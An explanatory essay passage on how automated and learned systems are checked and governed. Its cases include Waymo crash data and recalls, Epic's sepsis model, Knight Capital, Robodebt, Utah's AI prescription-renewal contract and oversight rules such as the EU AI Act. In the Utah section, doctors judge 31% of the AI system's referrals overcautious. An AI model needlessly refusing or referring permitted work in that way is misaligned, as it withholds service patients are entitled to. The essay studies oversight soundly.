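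Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that its vehicles had 359 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, with 189 of that difference between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Together with the 82% figure, this implies about 80 injury crashes, compared with a predicted 440 or so. Serious injuries are rarer, so their interval is wider, and the difference was statistically significant in only some of the time periods. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare. If human drivers would have had two over those miles, an equally safe fleet would have a one in seven chance of having none.

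The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any physical contact, while more than half of crashes between human drivers never reach the police. In *Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

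Counting only contacts judged reportable, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. About 18% of the cars' reported contacts met that standard, so counting all of them would have multiplied Waymo's total more than fivefold and made it look considerably worse than human drivers. The judgments are subjective, and the researchers could not match human mileage by time of day, which probably makes Waymo's result look worse than it should. Still, an outside group using a different method also found a large reduction.

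Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies release little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but is easy to misread. If a fleet cuts intersection crashes from 40 to 4 and rear-end crashes from 20 to 10, the share of rear-end crashes rises from 33% to 71% even though their number has halved.

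### School buses and closed lanes

Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In Texas and most other places in the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a software update.

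The software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, and it then sometimes classed a waiting taxi as being in the bus's way, so the taxi moved off. Both rules were sensible, but the software gave priority to the wrong one, which a test of either rule alone could have missed.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. Police had issued 12 citations, and no collision had occurred. When a whole fleet runs one program, both faults and repairs can reach every car.

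Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. The problem persisted after the repair, but the later violations could have a different cause.

One of these incidents involved a human verifier's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes what happened in Austin that January. A Waymo taxi correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so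 a count of Waymo's violations can't show whether its cars do this more often than local drivers do.

Waymo's cars had a separate problem with closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), and Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It later recalled all 4,488 vehicles, and the interim remedy was to keep them off freeways.

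Nobody could have predicted this from the 127-million-mile study. Its data end in September 2025, two months before Waymo began offering the public freeway rides, and its benchmark covers surface streets. An excellent record on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars will handle freeway roadworks. But the violations were obvious, and both the regulator and the company could take the cars off the freeway without waiting for an injury.

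### Neural networks flying a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental flight software. Since late 2022 that software has included learned controllers, which were trained in billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The controllers flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres. In later nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

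The test team backed up the networks with a monitoring system and a safety pilot. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe range. Engineers left this system unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run learned software. Like a shield, it can protect the aircraft without anyone having to verify the networks. A safety pilot is also always aboard, and FlightGlobal reports that none had to intervene during the dogfights.

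That result is encouraging, but it comes from only 21 test flights, by Edwards Air Force Base's count. Even if none had needed an intervention, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the intervention rate at about 14% of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the flights did not test one fixed system. ADBR quotes a programme member who described some differences between early flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

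The record therefore supports testing learned controllers inside tight limits with a pilot ready to take over. It provides little evidence about whether either safeguard can be safely removed, and the Air Force has kept pilots aboard. In 2026, The Aviationist reported tests of missile-evasion software on the X-62A, again with pilots who could disengage it. Outsiders also can't judge how well the networks fought in the first dogfights, because the outcomes are classified.

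### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

A data centre's scheduler chooses a machine for each new job. If jobs use up a machine's memory while half of its processors are idle, the idle half is wasted because nothing else will fit. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and repeatedly improve programs, found a short rule for avoiding this. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

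−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use both resources evenly. A machine with c = m = 0.2 scores −2.4. One with c = 0.2 and m = 0.5 scores −3.6, because the job would take half of its free memory and leave most of its processors idle.

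VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve's developers scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the winning rule had run in Google's data centres for more than a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

This is close to the ideal case for synthesised control logic. An engineer can read the whole rule and count its results within hours, and a bad choice normally wastes capacity without endangering anyone. The scheduler separately checks that a job fits on a machine before ranking it, so the rule can't overfill a machine. The main open question is how much of the results to attribute to the rule, since workloads and hardware also change over a year. Running the old and new rules side by side on similar machines would separate the rule's effect from those changes.

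Robots in factories have a shorter record. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and the success rate is not a guarantee. If that rate applies per part, a line handling 1,000 parts in a shift would have about 40 failures for someone to correct.

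### A sepsis alarm that learned from doctors' suspicions

Hospitals have much more trouble finding out whether a warning was right. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many US hospitals, also sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside evaluation in 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarises the study, which covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

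On the study's main measure, the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% in Epic's own fact sheet, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports. Random guessing would give 50%. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and about one in eight of those alerts was correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed.

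Part of the gap came from a disagreement about the contract, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes while the researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not meaningful for patients. The definition also determines when sepsis begins, and therefore whether an alert counts as early or late.

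Timing was a serious weakness. A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital (University of Michigan, 2024) found that the model was right 87% of the time when predictions from the whole stay counted, but 62% of the time when only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis counted. When the researchers used only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, the model gave higher scores to just 53% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy came from information that existed because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A hospital reviewing its old records could therefore find the model accurate even if its nurses were getting alerts about patients who were already having tests or treatment.

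A useful alert causes the opposite problem. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early antibiotics. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 25 of those cases. The records then show only 15 cases, so only 15 of the 40 correct alerts appear correct. If the developers train the next version on these records, that version may rate such patients as fairly low-risk and stop flagging them.

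Hospitals can avoid some of this by running a model silently before they switch on its alerts. Doctors then treat patients as usual, and the alerts can't affect the outcomes. Ordinary treatment can still affect them, so a silent run doesn't show what would have happened to untreated patients. Hospitals also need a trial to find out whether the alerts help.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. The new version relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the faults the Michigan researchers found, but a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next when each trains the model on its own patients.

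There are still few outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, although Epic had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health searched the literature from January 2018 to August 2025 and included only 22 outside studies, covering three kinds of model at 34 sites. A hospital will probably have to test the current version on its own wards to know how well it performs there.

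### Knight Capital had the feedback but no brake

Waymo and Epic's model each involve several difficulties at once. Two failures of ordinary automation are easier to analyze because people wrote all the rules and no training was involved.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, switched on new software for sending customers' orders to the market. According to a 2013 administrative order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a technician had copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a disused program called Power Peg. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so orders reaching the eighth server started the old program. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier engineers had moved the code that counted completed trades,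 and nobody had retested the program, so it kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had plenty of feedback. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails referring to an error in Power Peg, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and no one acted on them. Once trading began, the firm's positions grew within minutes to many times their normal size. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

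Knight also had part of the contract in place. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. A check that blocked further orders at the limit would have stopped most of the loss, even if no one understood the cause. Regulators already required brokers to have controls of this kind. Software could have acted on the feedback in time, but people could not, because they first had to work out what was happening.

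### Robodebt enforced a rule that misread the law

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed much more slowly. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, but tax records gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

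In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. Using that average, the scheme calculates that each payment should have been $450 lower and that she owes 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

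The arithmetic followed the explicit rule correctly, so it would have passed verification against that rule. Averaging is accurate only if a person earns the same amount every fortnight, which is a poor assumption for people who move in and out of work. A lawyer could have found the fault quickly by comparing the result with one casual worker's payslips.

A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against the approach in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a loss would have affected the whole scheme, but it kept using the method on other people. It also expected people who disputed a debt to produce payslips that were often years old, and many paid instead.

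The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. It promised refunds in 2020.

Unlike Knight's staff, who wanted to stop their system but didn't know how, the officials behind Robodebt could have stopped theirs at any time. They had received correct feedback from legal advice and tribunal rulings, but each ruling corrected one person's debt and left the rule in place. A contract for such a scheme could require the department to suspend a calculation after an adverse ruling until it wins an appeal or changes the rule.

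### Recent disputes over claims and credit

In claims handling and lending, disputes about learned models often reach the public through lawsuits, which contain allegations rather than measurements. In one US case, families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using a model called nH Predict to end payments for nursing care too early. In February 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The families say about 90% of appeals against these decisions succeed, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the model doesn't make coverage decisions.

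Even if both percentages are accurate, only 20 of every 10,000 refusals are appealed, and the other 9,980 could be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.

A credit case from July 2025 concerned a different part of the contract. Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested for this effect. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

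Repayment records could not have exposed such a fault, because a college's default rate may well help to predict who repays. The lender's contract also includes fair-lending law, and a lender can get feedback on that part as soon as it has made its decisions, by comparing approval rates between groups. For most loans other than mortgages, though, US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses.

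## Conditions that regulators and institutions set before use

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a system before it has an operating record, and for some of its decisions no record would show whether the system was right. They therefore set conditions on its use, specifying which cases it may handle, who reviews its decisions, what its operator must report and who can withdraw it. An auditor can quickly check whether a doctor reviewed a prescription, but may never learn whether it was the best one for the patient.

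### Aircraft failures too rare to count

Aviation needs such conditions because its worst failures are too rare to test for. Certification guidance for large airliners generally limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Regulators therefore look at how developers built the software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, developers trace requirements to the code that implements them and to the tests that check it. Developers can't trace requirements this way in a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement.

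The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described a substitute called learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper. The developer first defines the conditions in which the function will operate, such as the range of altitudes, weather and camera angles. These conditions are the contract's assumptions. The developer then shows that the training data cover these conditions, shows that the network performs well on separate data, and plans for monitoring in service. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA expects the network to stay fixed after approval. The agency left reinforcement learning, which produced many of the learned controllers in flight research, for later guidance.

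Few of these conditions are binding. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, and it plans a second, which would apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324), which was still a draft at the end of 2025. Without general rules, a developer has to agree on the terms of approval with the regulator for each project.

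### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some learned systems to change. A maker normally needs a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without another submission. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

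Suppose a maker wants to retrain the part of an insulin controller that predicts glucose. Its plan might let it retrain on new sensor data but release the new version only if prediction errors don't grow on a separate test set and simulated patients spend no more time with low glucose. Extending the controller to pregnant patients would fall outside this plan and need a new submission.

When a maker keeps testing new versions, a bad one may eventually pass by luck, so a plan is much stronger if it limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data.

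Separate FDA guidance from September 2023 covers physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, for example by raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug when pressure falls. The FDA recommends that makers analyse what happens when a sensor fails or a patient responds unusually, design a fallback mode for when automatic control can't continue, and consider whether staff will stay alert enough to take over. Both guidance documents are recommendations, but a maker that departs from an approved change plan may lose the exemption the plan provides.

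Insulin controllers also had trials that measured glucose directly. Utah had much less evidence about patients' health when it let an AI system renew prescriptions in January 2026, so it relied more on the contract.

### Utah's contract for prescription renewals

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for the company Doctronic, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although its heading still includes the word "draft".

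The contract lists 192 permitted drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, depression and asthma. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient verifies their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
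2. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It recommends renewal, or sends the case to a doctor if the answers fall outside its guidelines or raise a safety concern.

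Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Human review is supposed to shrink in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every decision afterwards, and then they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the 3/n rule would still allow a serious-harm rate of up to 1.2%, and that limit would apply to the system with a doctor checking every case.

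The last phase could be slow to reveal an uncommon fault. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a certain dangerous mistake in one of every 500, affecting four patients a month. A random 5% sample would include one of these cases every five months on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake.

### What the first results show

Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

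A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, about 720 renewals were recommended. The first doctor approved 655 of these, and the second approved about 43 more.

The 97% figure is higher than a full second review would give. The second doctor re-examined only the refusals, which could only raise the approval rate, and not the 655 approvals, where a disagreement would have lowered it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging,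 but two doctors who see the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong.

Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum rate. Utah's later contract with Legion Health, which covers some psychiatric drugs, requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not meet that standard, though the two companies may count requests for more information differently.

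Seven months after launch, doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal. Fierce Healthcare describes the next phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed contract requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. The state can amend the protocol in writing, so anyone judging the programme needs to know which version applies.

There is less information about patients' health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published after about three months, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system. The contract requires Doctronic to report harm it knows about, but the company may not learn of a patient who falls ill three months after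 a renewal and tells only their family doctor.

### Revising the contract

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. It objected that officials had not consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That review addresses the risk of an obviously unsafe renewal but doesn't fully answer the board's concern, since a series of individually reasonable renewals can leave a patient on a drug that someone should have reconsidered.

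The state then examined whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function or why a specialist stopped a treatment. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that this information matters most for chronic disease, which is what the programme treats. It still recommended encouraging access to records instead of requiring it, because pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew some prescriptions without full records. A requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

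The memo justifies this choice partly on the grounds that the permitted list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. It recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The original list was evidently less conservative than its description. The state's slides report that one drug has been removed, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the list has 191 drugs.

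Liability had a similar gap. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah agreed not to enforce its professional-conduct rules against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract, but patients kept their right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a patient with a $50,000 hospital bill might have recovered almost nothing despite having a right to sue. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and the slides list updated terms among the programme's improvements.

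Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health-law scholar Michelle Mello says courts have not settled the liability questions, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the permitted drugs low-risk and worries more about scope creep, in which approval for a narrow use quickly leads to much wider uses.

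In October 2026 Utah widened the programme with pilots for initial acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic-floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually run without human review. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence for first prescriptions, because when a prescription is renewed, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

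### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, chose a narrower task for its AI arbitrator. It launched the system on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone, without a hearing (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). Both sides must opt in, and Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that only arbitrations begun after the launch date qualify.

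Limiting the system to documents removes one of the hardest parts of judging, which is deciding whether a witness is lying. It also lets the human reviewer read everything the system read. Construction disputes often depend on invoices, schedules and contract terms, although these documents can conflict.

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes how the system reviews the submissions, identifies the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The system can learn from past awards how arbitrators usually decide, but not whether those decisions were right.

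The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. Neither figure measures the quality of the awards. More useful evidence would include how often human arbitrators change the draft, and whether arbitrators who decide the same cases without seeing it reach the same result.

Human review matters more in arbitration than in court because the losing side has little chance of correcting a mistake later. US courts can set aside an arbitration award for reasons such as fraud or evident bias, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the facts or the law. If the savings come from arbitrators spending less time on each case, that may weaken the main protection against a bad draft.

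### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act legally requires human control of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. They also include systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are generally not classed as high-risk.

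Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

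These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't define a correct judgment, so a court could meet all these requirements and still use a system that gives too little weight to mercy. The duties therefore support appeals but don't replace them.

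### Trading limits and bank models

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. These checks don't depend on whether the trading strategy is good. The broker must control the checks itself, so that a customer can't loosen them to suit its own software.

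Orders need a limit on their total value as well as a limit on each one. Suppose a faulty program sends 500 orders, each for 9,000 shares at $20. Each order is worth $180,000 and falls within a limit of 10,000 shares, but together they come to $90 million. A total limit of $5 million would stop the program at the 28th order. Knight Capital had a similar limit but had not connected it to the software that sent its orders.

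The rule leaves the size of the limits to the broker, whose chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Bank lending models can't have such a simple check, because a loan that meets every limit may still default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued SR 11-7, guidance that shaped how US banks manage the risk of relying on models. It asked for validation in three parts: a review of whether the model's design makes sense, ongoing checks that it works as intended, and a comparison of its predictions with outcomes. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to force changes.

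While waiting for loans to be repaid, a bank can track how often staff override the model. In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, revised guidance that puts more emphasis on matching the effort to the risk. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wants to assess loans with a language model has less specific guidance than one using a conventional credit score.

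### Who can stop the system

| Conditions | What is specified | Evidence required | Who monitors | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed approach | Operating conditions, data and human role | Development records and tests on separate data | Developer, operator and regulator | Operator or regulator |
| FDA change plan | Permitted updates and the tests they must pass | Results of those tests | Maker, with FDA oversight | Maker or FDA |
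| Utah renewals | Permitted drugs, renewals only, referral to doctors | Doctors' reviews and monthly reports | Doctronic and the state | Either one, at any time |
| AI arbitrator | Two-party construction cases on documents | Human review of each draft award | Association and arbitrator | Either party can decline it; the arbitrator can reject a draft |
| EU AI Act, judicial uses | Risk controls, logs and human oversight | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Provider, court and regulator | Court or regulator, without interfering in judges' decisions |
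| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Credit, capital, price and size limits | Regular reviews and annual certification | Broker | Software blocks the order; the broker can cut off access |
| Bank model guidance | Purpose, limits and validation | Design review, monitoring and outcomes | Bank's validators and examiners | Bank management |

Of these, only the trading rule requires software to block an action without waiting for a person. Utah can end the contract at any time for any reason, but someone first has to notice a problem and decide it is serious enough.

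*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using software to enforce more clinical rules while a system runs. The software would block a request outside the approved scope, require a clinician's confirmation before a high-risk step, and restrict or suspend a tool after repeated overrides or safety events. A scan-reading tool, for example, could not run on images taken with settings outside its tested range. The proposal is a design without test results, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't make an unvalidated model safe. It would still provide a way to enforce written conditions. In Utah's case, software could withhold a chlorthalidone renewal until a recent blood test was on file.

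### When human review is only a signature

Most of these arrangements rely on people to catch errors, but critics argue that those people often just approve what the machine suggests. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable.

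There is good evidence for the objection. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used an automated system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short can only confirm the software's result.

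Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can mislead even experienced reviewers. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

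But people don't always defer to automated advice. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The Dane County judge departed from the risk score's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the score was available. Utah's reviewers questioned 9% of recommended renewals and considered nearly a third of referrals unnecessary.

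An override rate alone can't show whether review works. A low rate may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, and a high rate may mean that reviewers are catching mistakes or ignoring good advice. Requiring a certain rate of agreement is therefore risky. Suppose a system like Legion's makes ten bad recommendations in its first 250. It fails the 98% test if a careful doctor catches eight of them, which gives 96.8% agreement, but passes with 99.2% if a hurried doctor catches only two.

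The best reply to the critics is to test the reviewers as well as the system. An institution can add deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and count how many the reviewers stop. If the reviewers stop all 30 errors in a varied set, the 3/n rule suggests that they miss fewer than about 10% of similar errors. Reviewers can also decide a sample of cases before seeing the machine's answer, which removes its influence and gives a fairer measure of agreement.

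Neither test helps if the reviewer lacks the necessary information. Utah's doctors judged renewals from what the AI had gathered. If a patient mentioned dizziness and the system left it out of the summary, a doctor who read only the summary could review the case carefully and still approve the wrong drug. To find such errors, a reviewer has to read the original conversation in some cases and call the patient in a few of those.
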